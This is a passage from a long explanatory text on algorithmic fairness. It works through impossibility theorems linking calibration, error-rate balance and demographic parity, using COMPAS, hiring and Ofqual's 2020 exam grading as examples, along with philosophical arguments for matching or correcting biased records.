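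Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of “fairness”*, also considers the ratio of people a system flags to people who have the outcome. COMPAS flagged 59% of Black defendants, while 51% of Black defendants had a new arrest. For white defendants, the figures were 35% and 39%. In Barenstein's corrected data, they are about 57% and 43% for Black defendants and 32% and 30% for white defendants. On these figures, COMPAS no longer flags too few white defendants, but it is still much harsher on Black defendants relative to their recorded arrests. Miconi proves that this ratio is part of the same conflict. If it is equal across groups with different base rates, at least one of the error rates must differ, and so must precision or its counterpart among people the system did not flag. In the hiring example, this ratio, precision and the hit rate were all equal, so the groups had to differ in the false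 positive rate and in precision's counterpart among rejected applicants. Miconi warns against using the theorem to excuse real discrimination, since a proof that some measure must differ does not explain why a particular one does.

### The same conflict in scores

Chouldechova's equation applies once someone has set a threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They required calibration in each group and balance between the groups. Balance means that the average score is the same in both groups among people who have the outcome, and also among people who do not. The proof takes four steps.

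1. In a calibrated group, a fraction r of the people with score r have the outcome. Adding up everyone's scores therefore gives the number of people who have the outcome, and the average score equals the base rate p.
2. Let x be the average score of people who have the outcome and y the average score of people who do not. Then px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x).
3. Suppose that two groups have different base rates but the same x and the same y. Then p/(1 − p) × (1 − x) must have the same value in both groups. Since p/(1 − p) differs, this is possible only if 1 − x = 0.
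4. So x = 1 and y = 0. No score can be above 1 or below 0, so everyone who has the outcome must have a score of exactly 1 and everyone else a score of exactly 0. The system predicts perfectly.

Suppose that calibrated scores averaged 0.6 for both Black and white reoffenders. With the base rates recorded in Broward County, Step 2 then gives an average score, among defendants with no new arrest, of 0.42 for Black defendants and 0.26 for white defendants. If better scores averaged 0.9 for reoffenders in both groups, these averages would be 0.11 and 0.06. The gap shrinks as prediction improves, and disappears only when prediction is perfect.

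The proof applies to any method of scoring. A judge who estimates risks in her head faces the same limit as a computer, and so does a developer who knows the exact chance of reoffending for every type of defendant. The other exception, equal base rates, ensures only that some score will pass the tests. A developer can give everyone the base rate as their score, but that score does not distinguish between people, and a more informative one may still fail.

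Demographic parity conflicts with both of the other requirements. Since a calibrated score averages p in each group, groups with different base rates must have different average scores. For such groups, equal selection rates can coexist with equal error rates only if the system selects people who have the outcome no more often than people who do not, which makes it useless. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, derive these conflicts together and trace the debate to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers on educational and employment tests proposed several definitions of fairness and found that they could not all hold. Their own, broader theorem shows that if the groups' data differ at all, another test will detect a difference however many tests of a certain kind a system passes, even if base rates are equal. The theorem limits what a checklist of tests can establish, but it does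 not show that every remaining difference is unjust, since two groups can differ in ways that have no bearing on a decision.

A developer who cannot have calibration and both kinds of balance might keep calibration and only one kind of balance. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) showed that this is often possible, but that it can mean making predictions worse for one group. Suppose the hiring firm has calibrated scores. In group A, they average 0.80 for people who succeed and 0.20 for people who do not. In group B, the averages are 0.70 and 0.13. The firm wants the average for people who do not succeed to be the same in both groups. It cannot improve its predictions for group A, so it has to make its predictions for group B worse.

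It can do this by choosing 42% of group B at random and replacing their scores with 0.30, the group's base rate. The scores remain calibrated, because 30% of a random sample of group B will succeed. The average score for people who do not succeed is now 0.20 in both groups. But the average for people in group B who do succeed falls from 0.70 to 0.53, so their disadvantage compared with group A grows from 10 points to 27. Pleiss and colleagues proved that no other method can do better under these conditions. The method fails when the predictions for one group are so poor that even ignoring all information about the other group would not make its errors as large. Pleiss and colleagues call the result unsettling, since few hospitals or courts would accept discarding information about people chosen at random, and suggest that it may be better to choose either calibration or balanced errors.

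### How large the conflict is

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score which nearly meets all their conditions must come from a situation that nearly fits one of the exceptions. That does not tell a developer how large the violations will be in an ordinary case. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give a formula for their total. It applies to any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, even if it is wrong for each group separately, and to outcomes that either happen or do not:

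**calibration gap + balance gap = mean squared error × difference in group shares**

The calibration gap compares people with the same score and measures how much more often one group has the outcome. The balance gap compares people with the same outcome and measures how much higher one group's scores are. Each gap is a weighted sum, with the most weight on scores or outcomes that are common and include many people from both groups. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between a person's score and their outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it did not). The last term is one group's share of the people who have the outcome minus its share of the people who do not, which is zero if the groups have equal base rates.

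The formula applies to decisions if we treat them as a score with two values. In the hiring example, these are the success rates of selected applicants (80%) and rejected applicants (13.3%). The mean squared error is 0.133. Group A makes up 62.5% of the applicants who succeeded and 41.7% of those who did not, a difference of 0.208. The total is therefore 0.133 × 0.208 = 0.028. Because precision and hit rates are equal across the groups, this total must come entirely from the other two gaps, with 60% from the difference in success rates among rejected applicants and 40% from the difference in false positive rates.

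ProPublica's counts give a total of 0.026 for COMPAS. The error rates account for 56% of this. The rest comes from the gap in precision and the gap in rearrest rates among people rated low, which were 35% for Black defendants and 29% for white defendants. COMPAS therefore met Northpointe's own standard only approximately. Weak prediction also contributed to the conflict. As a two-value score, COMPAS has a mean squared error of 0.226, only slightly better than the 0.249 from giving every defendant the overall rearrest rate. Under the formula, a tool with half the error would also have half the total.

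Elzayn and Goldin tested the formula by training models on the COMPAS data with more and more inputs. As the formula predicts, the total fell when accuracy improved. They then applied several standard methods for making models fairer, which tended to reduce one gap by enlarging another. When these methods also made the model less accurate, the total grew.

A small total does not prove fairness, because gaps with opposite signs cancel. The formula also measures accuracy against the recorded outcome, so a model that learns where police patrol can have a smaller total without predicting crime any better.

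### Ways round the theorems

These theorems all depend on conditions that researchers have tried relaxing. The simplest change is to accept rates that are close instead of equal. Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023) show in *The Possibility of Fairness* that allowing slight differences lets a large set of models meet criteria that seem incompatible. They conclude that fairness on several measures is much more achievable than people had believed.

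The COMPAS figures support this up to a point. Suppose a court tolerates differences of up to five points. Chouldechova's equation would then allow precision of 64% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, hit rates of 47% and 52%, and false positive rates of 28% and 23%. But COMPAS would miss 53% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. Among people rated low, 44% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants would have a new arrest, a gap of 15 points, up from six. Whether the approximate solution counts as fair therefore depends on whether the court also checks that last rate. Tolerances work best when base rates are close or predictions are good.

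Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, require the scores to be calibrated but require equal error rates only in the decisions based on those scores. The hiring firm could meet both requirements with two scores per group. In group A, 500 people get a score of 80% and 500 get 20%. In group B, 380 people get 63% and 620 get about 10%. The scores are calibrated if 240 of the 380 succeed and 60 of the 620 do. A manager who hires everyone above 50%, regardless of group, then hires 80% of the people in each group who would succeed (the hit rate) and 20% of those who would not (the false positive rate).

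This does not contradict the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, because the two groups' average scores still differ among people with the same outcome. The firm gives up equal precision, since 80% of the recruits from group A succeed but only 63% of those from group B. The method also assumes that the manager acts rationally on the score alone. If the manager knew more about the applicants or used a threshold of 70%, the error rates would no longer be equal. Reich and Vijaykumar add that equal error rates generally require some decisions that differ from the most accurate ones, even when the scores are calibrated.

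The example also shows that calibrated scores do not guarantee predictive parity. The manager used one threshold for everyone, but the people above it had better prospects in one group than in the other. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) gives a procedure for making the best possible decisions when the success rate must be equal across groups, both among people selected and among people rejected. The procedure uses a separate rule for each group and sometimes decides at random. It can also find the decisions that come closest to equal error rates while keeping parity, often with little loss of performance. But it needs data on each person's group, and some difference in error rates normally remains.

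A more radical proposal is to change the base rates. The classic theorems treat people's behaviour as fixed, but a taxpayer may be more honest if she expects an audit. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) models an institution that classifies people and also sets the consequences, such as the size of a fine or benefit. The institution first equalises the error rates by adding randomness to its decisions. It then adjusts the consequences for each group until equal shares of both groups comply. The base rates are then equal, so error-rate balance and predictive parity can both hold.

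The drawback is that two people who receive the same decision may face different consequences because of their group. For instance, if members of one group find it harder to comply, the institution may have to offer them a larger reward or threaten them with a larger fine. Penn and Patty compare this with means-tested benefits and fines scaled to income, and identify conditions under which equal consequences would also work. The proposal also assumes that people know how the institution will classify them, that they respond to incentives, and that the institution can set those incentives precisely. These assumptions are more plausible for tax audits than for pretrial risk scores. A court that used the method might have to threaten defendants of one race with harsher treatment, and their recorded arrests would still depend partly on the police.

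Some conflicts arise because an outcome has only two possible values. Elzayn and Goldin construct a case in which the outcome can be any number from 0 to 1 and the model is given only whether it is above or below one half. One group makes up 90% of the people in the upper half and 10% of those in the lower, but within each half the two groups have the same distribution of outcomes. The model predicts 0.75 for everyone in the upper half and 0.25 for everyone in the lower. Its predictions are calibrated and balanced for both groups, although they are imperfect and the groups' average outcomes differ. This works because, once a person's half is known, their group adds no information about their outcome. If one group's members in the upper half tended to have higher outcomes than the other's, the model would no longer be calibrated for each group. Elzayn and Goldin also give conditions under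 which the impossibility returns.

### When the base rates are wrong

All these results use recorded base rates, so an error in the record can create a conflict. In the version of the hiring example with faulty ratings, supervisors recorded success rates of 50% in group A and 30% in group B, but the true rates were 50% and 51%. When applied to the ratings, the two kinds of test support different complaints. Group B can object that its members who were rated unsuccessful were less likely to get a job than group A's. Group A can object that a larger share of its rejected members were rated successful. A change that satisfies one complaint will tend to strengthen the other.

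Judged by the true outcomes, both tests show group B at a disadvantage. Its hit rate is much lower than group A's, and 36% of its rejected applicants were good workers, compared with 20% of group A's. Elzayn and Goldin's total is close to zero here only because the balance gap (about +0.027) and the calibration gap (about −0.029) have opposite signs, even though both put group B at a disadvantage. With almost equal base rates, the theorems no longer rule out reducing both gaps at once, and the firm could do so by training and testing a new system on accurate measures of work.

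After Barenstein's correction, the recorded base rates in Broward County still differ by 13 percentage points. Arrest data cannot be used to separate the effects of offending and policing on that difference, or to estimate how much of the COMPAS conflict would remain if courts could observe offences directly.

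## Arguments for matching the record and for correcting it

When the data cannot show how much of a difference between two groups is real, anyone who builds or judges a score has to make an assumption about that. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, argued that almost all methods for making algorithms fair depend on one of two such assumptions, usually unstated. Much of the disagreement over whether a score should match the record or correct it comes from people making different assumptions.

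### Two assumptions about the data

Friedler and colleagues use the example of a college admissions office that wants to judge qualities such as ability and diligence but sees only stand-ins such as test scores and school grades. They call a procedure fair if applicants who are close in the qualities that matter get similar decisions. The college cannot check this directly, so it has to assume something about how the qualities and the data are related.

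One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the data capture the qualities with little distortion. Suppose the difference between any two applicants' test scores is within δ of the difference in their ability, and the college rates applicants so that the difference between their ratings is within δ′ of the difference between their scores. The difference between their ratings is then within δ + δ′ of the difference in their ability. Applicants of similar ability get similar ratings, so the college can be fair by treating people with similar data alike. This guarantee fails for yes-or-no decisions, because two nearly identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

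The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that ability has nearly the same distribution in every group, even if the data show otherwise. On this assumption, any gap in test scores comes from the test or from something else that the college should ignore. If the college gives every group the same distribution of decisions, those decisions reflect the groups' similar ability better than the scores do.

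Each procedure does harm if its assumption is wrong. If a test understates one group's ability, a college that treats applicants with equal scores alike will underrate that group's applicants. If the groups really differ in ability, a college that equalises admission rates will reject some members of the stronger group while accepting less able members of the other.

*Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out that the two assumptions cannot both be true when the recorded outcomes differ between groups. Both are false, however, if a biased test exaggerates a real gap.

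Evidence for either view is scarce because the true outcome is usually impossible to measure, as *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) notes. Where a second measure exists, it can test both views. For example, the phone data on speeding in Florida are evidence for "we're all equal" and against treating citations as an accurate record of speeding. In college admissions, Friedler and colleagues cite research showing that verbal questions on the SAT, a US entrance test, work differently for African American students.

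However, evidence against one assumption does not show that the other is true. In the American health data, spending understated how ill Black patients were, but the two groups were not equally ill either.

Friedler and colleagues also allow a second reading of "we're all equal", which no measurement could confirm or refute. On this reading, groups may differ in ability by the time they apply, but the college should treat the groups as equal because the difference comes from things outside the applicants' control, such as the quality of their neighbourhood schools. Someone who holds this view can accept that the test is accurate and still object to how the college uses it.

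### The case for matching

The main argument for calibration is that a score should mean the same thing for every group. If a score of 7 meant a 60% risk for one group and a 40% risk for another, a judge would have to look up the defendant's group or misjudge the risk. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, writes that a score should have the same value as evidence whatever the person's group. Otherwise, he thinks, the system seems to treat people differently because of their group.

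The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposes a related requirement, that differences between groups' average scores should mirror differences between their base rates. In his view, when one group poses a higher risk than another, giving both the same average score is unfair. *Algorithmic Fairness*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that summarises his work, offers airport security as a counterexample. Most people think it fair that everyone's bag is scanned, even though passengers pose different risks.

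Another argument is that decisions should rest on the best available prediction. In a talk announced as *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, the statistician Sharad Goel argues that it is often better to treat people alike when they pose similar risks, and that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect. For example, a lender that lowers its threshold for one group to equalise error rates may lend to more people in that group who will default and damage their credit.

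Goel also warns that calibration does little to guarantee equitable decisions. Suppose a lender ignores applicants' incomes and scores everyone by their neighbourhood's average chance of repaying. If Black and white residents of each neighbourhood repay equally often, the scores are calibrated by race. But the lender will refuse reliable borrowers in poor neighbourhoods, many of whom may be Black. The lender is at fault under the argument from prediction, because it discards useful information, but not under the argument from equal meaning.

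Which prediction is best also depends on whose purposes it serves. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) objects that most definitions of fairness build in the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, and treat bias as a departure from them. He wants researchers to study how automated decisions change people's welfare instead. A bank can use a forecast of default to estimate its possible loss on a loan, but not how much the loan would help the borrower.

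### Hedden's coins

Hedden tested the statistical criteria by looking for a predictor that is plainly fair and checking which criteria it violates. In his example, each person receives a coin at random and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

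Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| **Base rate** | 50% | 50% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
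| **False positive rate** | 30% | 40% |
| **False negative rate** | 10% | 40% |
| **Precision** | 75% | 60% |
| Share who get tails among those predicted tails | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| **Selection rate** (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Every row below the base rate is a proposed test of fairness, and the predictor fails all ten. It passes only calibration, because three-quarters of the people with a score of 0.75 get heads, and so on for the other scores. Yet it does not use anyone's room to make predictions, and no other method could be expected to predict better. The impossibility theorems do not explain the failures, because the base rates are equal. The rooms differ only in how predictable their coins are. Most of room A's coins clearly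 favor one side, while all of room B's are close to even, so the same rule makes more mistakes in room B.

Hedden concludes that none of the ten criteria is necessary for fairness. He grants that failing one can be evidence that something is wrong, and that calibration alone is not enough for fairness. He also admits that the case is artificial, since room membership, unlike race, has no history of oppression and does not influence the features used for prediction. But a single fair predictor that fails a criterion is enough to show that the criterion is not necessary for fairness.

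Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that his example covers only an unusual kind of prediction. The number on a coin's label describes that coin alone, because someone can toss it many times to learn its chance of landing heads. A person's next ten years can't be repeated, so a forecaster estimates a 50-year-old's chance of dying of cancer in that time by following 1,000 other 50-year-olds and using the share who die of it. Court and credit scores are also based on other people's outcomes. Viganò and colleagues argue that such scores conflict with a person's right to be treated as an individual, though other considerations can outweigh that right, and that fairness may therefore demand more of these scores than of coin labels.

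Hedden partly anticipated this. He asks readers to imagine a perfectly calibrated score for something like loan defaults, with the borrowers assigned at random to two rooms. The score may fail the same tests without being unfair to anyone because of their room. This extends his argument beyond coins, but it still assumes that each score equals the individual's own probability, which Viganò and colleagues say forecasters usually cannot know. Their reply is compatible with error rates mattering in real systems, but does not by itself show that they do.

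Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, criticizes calibration, the criterion that had not been ruled out. People belong to many groups at once, and a score that is calibrated for some groups may be miscalibrated for others. In her example, eight groups of equal size all have a score of 8 out of 10, but the outcome is more common in some groups than in others.

| | Men | Women |
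|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race and by age, because the outcome occurs for 80% of Black people, 80% of white people, and 80% of each age group with a score of 8. But it occurs for 92.5% of the men with that score and only 67.5% of the women. If Emily, a white woman aged 20, scores 8, her chance is 80% if the judge groups her with white people, 67.5% with women, and 70% with white women aged 20. Philosophers call this dependence on the choice of group the reference class problem, and calibration by race does not solve it.

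Calibrating for more groups helps, but only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every possible group, because one can always form a group from the people an imperfect predictor got wrong. Hu's argument refutes the claim that calibration gives each individual's score a fixed meaning. Calibration by race can still rule out the same score carrying a higher average risk for one race than for another.

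Other critics doubt that fairness always requires calibration. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* observes that in ordinary hiring, people do not regard a lack of calibration as proof of unfair bias, and finds no reason to judge algorithms differently. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, give examples where miscalibration is discriminatory and others where it is not, and warn against generalising from either.

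### England's exam grades in 2020

In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, graded a year of pupils on the principle that equal grades should mean the same thing. The pandemic had forced the government to cancel A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. The government wanted grades comparable with those of earlier years, so that universities and employers could trust an A from 2020 as much as one from 2019. Schools submitted a grade for every pupil in every subject and a ranking of the pupils. The teachers were generous, and about 38% of their grades were A or A*, the two highest, compared with about 25% of actual results in 2019.

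For larger classes, Ofqual kept the ranking and set the teachers' grades aside. It predicted the share of pupils who should get each grade in roughly this way:

**predicted share = school's share in recent years + (share expected from this year's pupils' earlier exams − share expected from past pupils' earlier exams)**

It then gave out grades in order of rank. If 10% of a school's past pupils had earned an A*, and this year's pupils had done well enough in earlier exams to add three percentage points, about the top 13% would get an A*. At a school with no recent A*, even the best pupil was unlikely to get one, however good her work was.

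When pupils received their results on 13 August, Ofqual had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades and raised 2.2%. Pupils protested in the streets, and some of them had lost university places because of how earlier pupils at their school had done. Ofqual used the teachers' grades in very small classes, because past results are a poor guide to how a handful of pupils will do. Private schools had more of these classes, and the proportion of their grades that were A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points from the year before, compared with 2.0 points at state comprehensives.

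Hu and Viganò and colleagues describe this kind of dispute. Ofqual could defend its grades as comparable on average, but it had treated a pupil's school as her reference class, judging her by data about other people. The grades could be about right for a school as a whole but badly wrong for its best pupil.

On 17 August the government gave way and awarded pupils the higher of their teachers' grade and the calculated grade. The share of A and A* grades rose from about 28% under Ofqual's method to about 38%. UCAS, the university admissions service, estimated that about 15,000 applicants rejected by their first-choice university now met its conditions. The government lifted its cap on student numbers, and some universities with full courses asked applicants to start a year later.

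The reversal helped the pupils whom Ofqual had marked down, but it meant that grades were no longer comparable. Work that earned a B in 2019 might have earned an A a year later, and a pupil with a strict teacher could lose out to one with a generous teacher. Grades returned to roughly their 2019 level only in 2023.

### The case for correcting

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that calibration and predictive parity concern what to believe about how likely someone with a given score is to reoffend. In her view, fairness concerns what a court then does, so it matters how the court balances wrongly detaining people against releasing people who reoffend. A court that wrongly detains many people in order to miss few reoffenders gives little weight to wrongful detention. If it strikes that balance for one race and a more lenient one for another, it may value the two groups'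 liberty differently.

In ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, for example, the false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.6 times their false negative rate, while for white defendants it was half their false negative rate. Hellman treats such a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness in itself. Her view is therefore consistent with Hedden's coin example, where the ratio is 3 in one room and 1 in the other although the predictor treats everyone by the same rule. An unequal ratio can come from carelessness about one group or from a difference in how predictable the groups are, and only further investigation will show which. She adds that more accurate prediction reduces this unfairness, which gives her common ground with people who defend matching.

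Other philosophers judge fairness by whether the decision-maker could have done better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King ask whether the decision-maker cares equally about each group, and treat unequal error ratios as evidence that it does not. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developer could improve it without making predictions unreasonably worse for everyone else. Hedden's predictor passes Lazar and Stone's test too, because nobody could improve its predictions for room B.

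Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell make a broader argument against tests that rely on recorded outcomes in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*. They call a test "bias preserving" if a system that reproduced the record perfectly would always pass it. Calibration, predictive parity and error-rate balance are all bias preserving. Demographic parity is "bias transforming", because a perfect copy of the record fails it whenever base rates differ. In the hiring example with faulty ratings, a system that selected exactly the recruits whom supervisors had rated a success would pass every bias-preserving test but turn away 210 good workers from group B.

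Wachter and colleagues connect this to two legal ideas of equality. Formal equality means treating like cases alike, while substantive equality also requires removing the obstacles that give some groups worse chances. They argue that EU non-discrimination law aims at substantive equality, so an organisation that merely preserves existing inequality works against the law's purpose and should have to justify its choice of test. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) finds that the moral assumptions behind fairness tests often go unstated, as do those behind the reasoning of the EU's Court of Justice. If so, developers may need more than a general aim of substantive equality to decide which test to use.

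Hedden counts the fact that a perfect system can fail demographic parity against parity, since a system that correctly predicted everyone's behaviour would hardly be unfair just because base rates differed. Wachter and colleagues draw the opposite lesson, but they are discussing a system that reproduces an institution's records, not one that predicts what people will actually do. These systems differ when the record is wrong, and both arguments can then be sound. If the record is right, the systems are the same, and the disagreement is about whether a decision should make up for the injustice that produced the record.

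One practical objection to correction is that a developer can meet demographic parity without regard to individual merit. A milder version, conditional demographic parity, requires equal selection rates only among people who share a legitimate qualification, such as a licence the job requires. This takes merit into account, but someone has to decide which qualifications are legitimate, and earlier discrimination may have affected who holds them.

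The other objection is that anyone who corrects a record must decide how much to correct it. If supervisors marked down 210 good workers in group B, selecting 500 from each group would be about right. If they marked down only 70, selecting 500 from group B would mean taking at least 130 people who had not done good work. The firm cannot tell from its files which is true, but leaving the ratings alone is also a decision, because it sets the correction at zero.

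### Matching the test to the distortion

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, treat part of this dispute as a question about how the data arose. They begin with counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same prediction if she had belonged to another group. Because nobody can observe this directly, they work out which ordinary test is equivalent to it under each of three distortions in the data.

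| Distortion | Example | Equivalent test |
|---|---|---|
| **Measurement error:** group affects how the outcome is recorded, but not the outcome itself | Police bias affects whose crimes lead to prosecution, but race does not affect who commits them | Demographic parity |
| **Selection on the outcome:** outcome and group both affect who is in the data | People who are ill, and people of higher social status, are more likely to have a laboratory test | Error-rate balance |
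| **Selection on the inputs:** inputs and group both affect who is in the data | A bank has data only on people who chose it, partly because of their finances and their group | Calibration |

A counterfactually fair score can use only information that a person's group does not affect. Under measurement error, this information has the same distribution in every group, so the scores do too, which is demographic parity. Under selection on the outcome, gaps in the data create a false link between group and outcome. But among people with the same outcome, the usable information is unrelated to group, so error rates are equal across groups. Under selection on the inputs, knowing a person's group does not help predict the outcome once the usable information is known. People with the same score therefore have the outcome equally often in every group, which is calibration.

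Anthis and Veitch checked this on a standard income dataset, adding an invented group and each distortion in turn. Their counterfactually fair model met the matching test almost exactly every time, with groups differing by at most 0.004. On the other tests, the differences ranged from 0.08 to 0.82. With measurement error, the model was less accurate than an ordinary one on the distorted data (77.0% against 82.8%), but more accurate on the undistorted data (82.0% against 80.3%).

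On this account, people who disagree about which test to use may disagree about what went wrong with the record, and evidence can help resolve that disagreement. In the hiring example, biased supervisors distorted the ratings of two groups that did almost equally good work, so the right test is demographic parity. If race affects prosecution but not offending, parity is also the right test for a court's risk score, although neither ProPublica nor Northpointe based its case on parity.

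All three results assume that the link between group and outcome is "purely spurious", meaning that group membership has no real effect on the outcome. The American health data show why this assumption matters. Spending was a distorted measure of illness, but Black patients really were sicker, and demographic parity ignores that difference. Parity would have given them only about 12% of the places, their share of the patients studied, which is less than even the flawed algorithm gave them.

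The counterfactual can also be unclear. Anthis and Veitch imagine Bob, a Black defendant, and ask what it would mean for him to have been white. Would he have had white parents, or would his parents have had white parents themselves? Would he have grown up in the same neighbourhood and gone to the same school? They leave these questions open, but the answers affect which facts about Bob a fair score may use.

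### Accurate records of unjust conditions

When job discrimination causes people to default on loans and the bank records those defaults correctly, the link between group membership and default is real, so Anthis and Veitch's results do not identify a fairness test. The remaining dispute is over what the bank owes people whom others have wronged.

Friedler and colleagues show how the choice between matching the record and correcting it depends on the purpose of a decision. A college might want to admit the applicants who have achieved most by the time they apply, those who had the most potential at birth, or similar shares of every social class. Friedler and colleagues draw on the economist John Roemer, who holds that people should be held responsible for their own effort and choices but not for the circumstances of their birth. People who accept this principle can still disagree about when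 in life society should correct for those circumstances. Someone who thinks this should happen at university admission will want the college to treat the groups as equal, while someone who thinks schools should already have done it may want the college to judge applicants by their results.

The consequences of a mistaken correction matter too. A student with weak preparation may catch up if the college teaches her well, but a bank's good reasons for approving a loan will not help a borrower repay it if her wages are too low.

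Hedden would often prefer to correct injustice through other policies rather than by changing a predictive score. He compares such a score to a congestion charge, which reduces traffic but takes a larger share of poor drivers' income. A government could exempt poor drivers, which would complicate the scheme, or it could keep the charge and cut their income tax. Similarly, it could leave an accurate score alone and reduce inequality through reparations, criminal justice reform or different decision thresholds. But he recognises that such policies may be politically impossible, and that the company that designs a score usually has no power to enact them. He thinks that in some of these cases there is good reason to modify or abandon even a fair predictor, and that public bodies may have a stricter duty to do so than private ones.

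An institution can also keep the score but respond to it differently. Mayson, in the law article *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), argues that where courts can measure risk reliably, they should respond with support rather than restraint whenever possible. A defendant with a high score might then get drug treatment or housing help instead of jail. An accurate record of disadvantage would direct help to the people who suffered it, much as health systems use scores to find patients who need extra care.

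A bank has less scope for this, because its applicants want the loan itself. It can offer a smaller loan or a longer term, but if it lends to more people who are likely to default, someone has to bear the losses. That may be the bank's owners, or other customers who pay higher interest rates. Employers may have treated some of those customers unjustly too. A government guarantee would spread the losses among taxpayers, which is easier to defend if the whole society shares responsibility for the discrimination than if only certain employers do.

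## What correction costs in accuracy, and how the answer depends on the record

A correction can have drawbacks, such as extra loan defaults. Researchers usually measure these drawbacks as a loss of accuracy, where accuracy is the share of decisions that agree with the recorded outcome. A fairness requirement can never raise the highest accuracy a developer can achieve, because it only restricts which rules she can choose.

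This produces a trade-off curve, which plots the best achievable accuracy against the permitted gap between groups. Accuracy is highest when any gap is allowed, and it stays level or falls as the permitted gap shrinks. The fall usually starts gently, because the first people a correction affects are close to the threshold, and detaining someone with a 29% risk instead of someone with a 31% risk makes little difference. Later swaps involve people whose risks are further apart, so each one lowers accuracy more. If people are spread evenly across the scores near the threshold, closing half the gap loses about a quarter as much accuracy as closing all of it.

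A real system can lie below the curve because its developer left out useful information or chose a poor model, in which case she can improve accuracy and fairness together. A fairness constraint can also improve accuracy on new cases if it stops a model from learning chance patterns in its training data. The curve describes only the best possible rules, measured against one record.

### The cost in public safety

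*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) gave an influential early estimate of the loss from correction in bail decisions. It assumes that a court wants to prevent violent crime but also counts each detention as a harm. Let p be a defendant's risk of violent crime and c the harm of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented. Detaining the defendant then brings a net benefit of p − c, so the court does best to detain everyone whose risk is above c, whatever their race. The paper proves that if the court must also equalise detention rates or false positive rates across races, it does best with a separate threshold for each race.

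To estimate the loss in accuracy, they used ProPublica's data on 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County. They treated arrests for violent crime within two years as an accurate record of who had reoffended violently. Their own risk model, which didn't use race, predicted slightly better than COMPAS. They then compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants, averaging the results over 100 random splits of the data into training and test sets.

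| Requirement | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates (demographic parity) | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Under demographic parity, a court that detained 300 of every 1,000 defendants would hold about 51 lower-risk people in place of 51 higher-risk ones. But the single threshold detained Black defendants at a higher rate, 40% compared with 18% of white defendants. Among people with no later violent arrest, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

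Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledged that arrests are an imperfect record of crime, but thought the problem was smaller for violent offences. Fogliato and colleagues found that police across 16 states missed more violent crimes by Black offenders than by white ones. If the same was true in Broward County, the true loss from parity would probably be larger than these estimates. It would probably be smaller if arrests there exaggerated Black defendants' offending.

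Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) later made a general case, in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, for applying one threshold to the most accurate risk estimates available. They would let a model use group membership where it improves the estimates. Women, for example, commit fewer violent crimes than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that ignores sex can overstate women's risk. Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men for this reason. They allow exceptions where a decision has wider effects. A bank might set separate lending standards for each group to distribute wealth better in the long run, and a university might want a diverse student body.

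Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in a longer paper with the same title, add that the usual fairness definitions typically lead to "strongly Pareto dominated" policies. A policy is Pareto dominated if another available policy does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. If they are right, even someone willing to give up some accuracy to reduce a disparity should choose policies by their results instead of requiring them to meet a formal definition of fairness.

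Corbett-Davies and Goel recognise that label bias can corrupt risk estimates. They see no easy solution and doubt that fairness constraints can generally provide one. They think developers should instead take more care over which outcome they predict and how they measure it.

### The hiring example judged twice

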